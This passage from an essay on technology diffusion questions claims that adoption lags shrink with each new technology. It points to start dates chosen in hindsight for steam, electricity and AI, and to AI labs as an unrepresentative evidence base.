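The length of the lag also depends on a starting date chosen in hindsight. Crafts counts from Watt's patent in 1769, but Thomas Newcomen's engines had been pumping water out of mines since 1712, and counting from then would add more than fifty years. The lag for electricity was about 40 years from the first commercial power stations, or 50 from the dynamos of the early 1870s. For AI, one could start with the transformer in 2017, ChatGPT in 2022, or the first neural networks in the 1950s. The claim that the lag gets shorter with each new technology therefore relies on three or four cases and a free choice of starting dates.

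Opponents of the "normal technology" view have a selection problem of their own. Their best evidence that AI can shorten the lag comes from AI labs. Lab staff know the tools better than anyone, work almost entirely on computers and can often check results within minutes, while hospitals and building firms have none of these advantages.

A fairer comparison would start from what people believed at the time. A historian could list the inventions that engineers and journalists thought most promising in 1900 or 1950 and count how many met those expectations. The list would also need inventions that experts had underrated, such as the mainframe computer. Ding and Dafoe mention a government survey from the late 1940s which estimated that about 100 mainframes would meet all of America's needs. For AI, dated forecasts like those Todd scored already provide part of this record, because forecasters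 made them before knowing the outcome.
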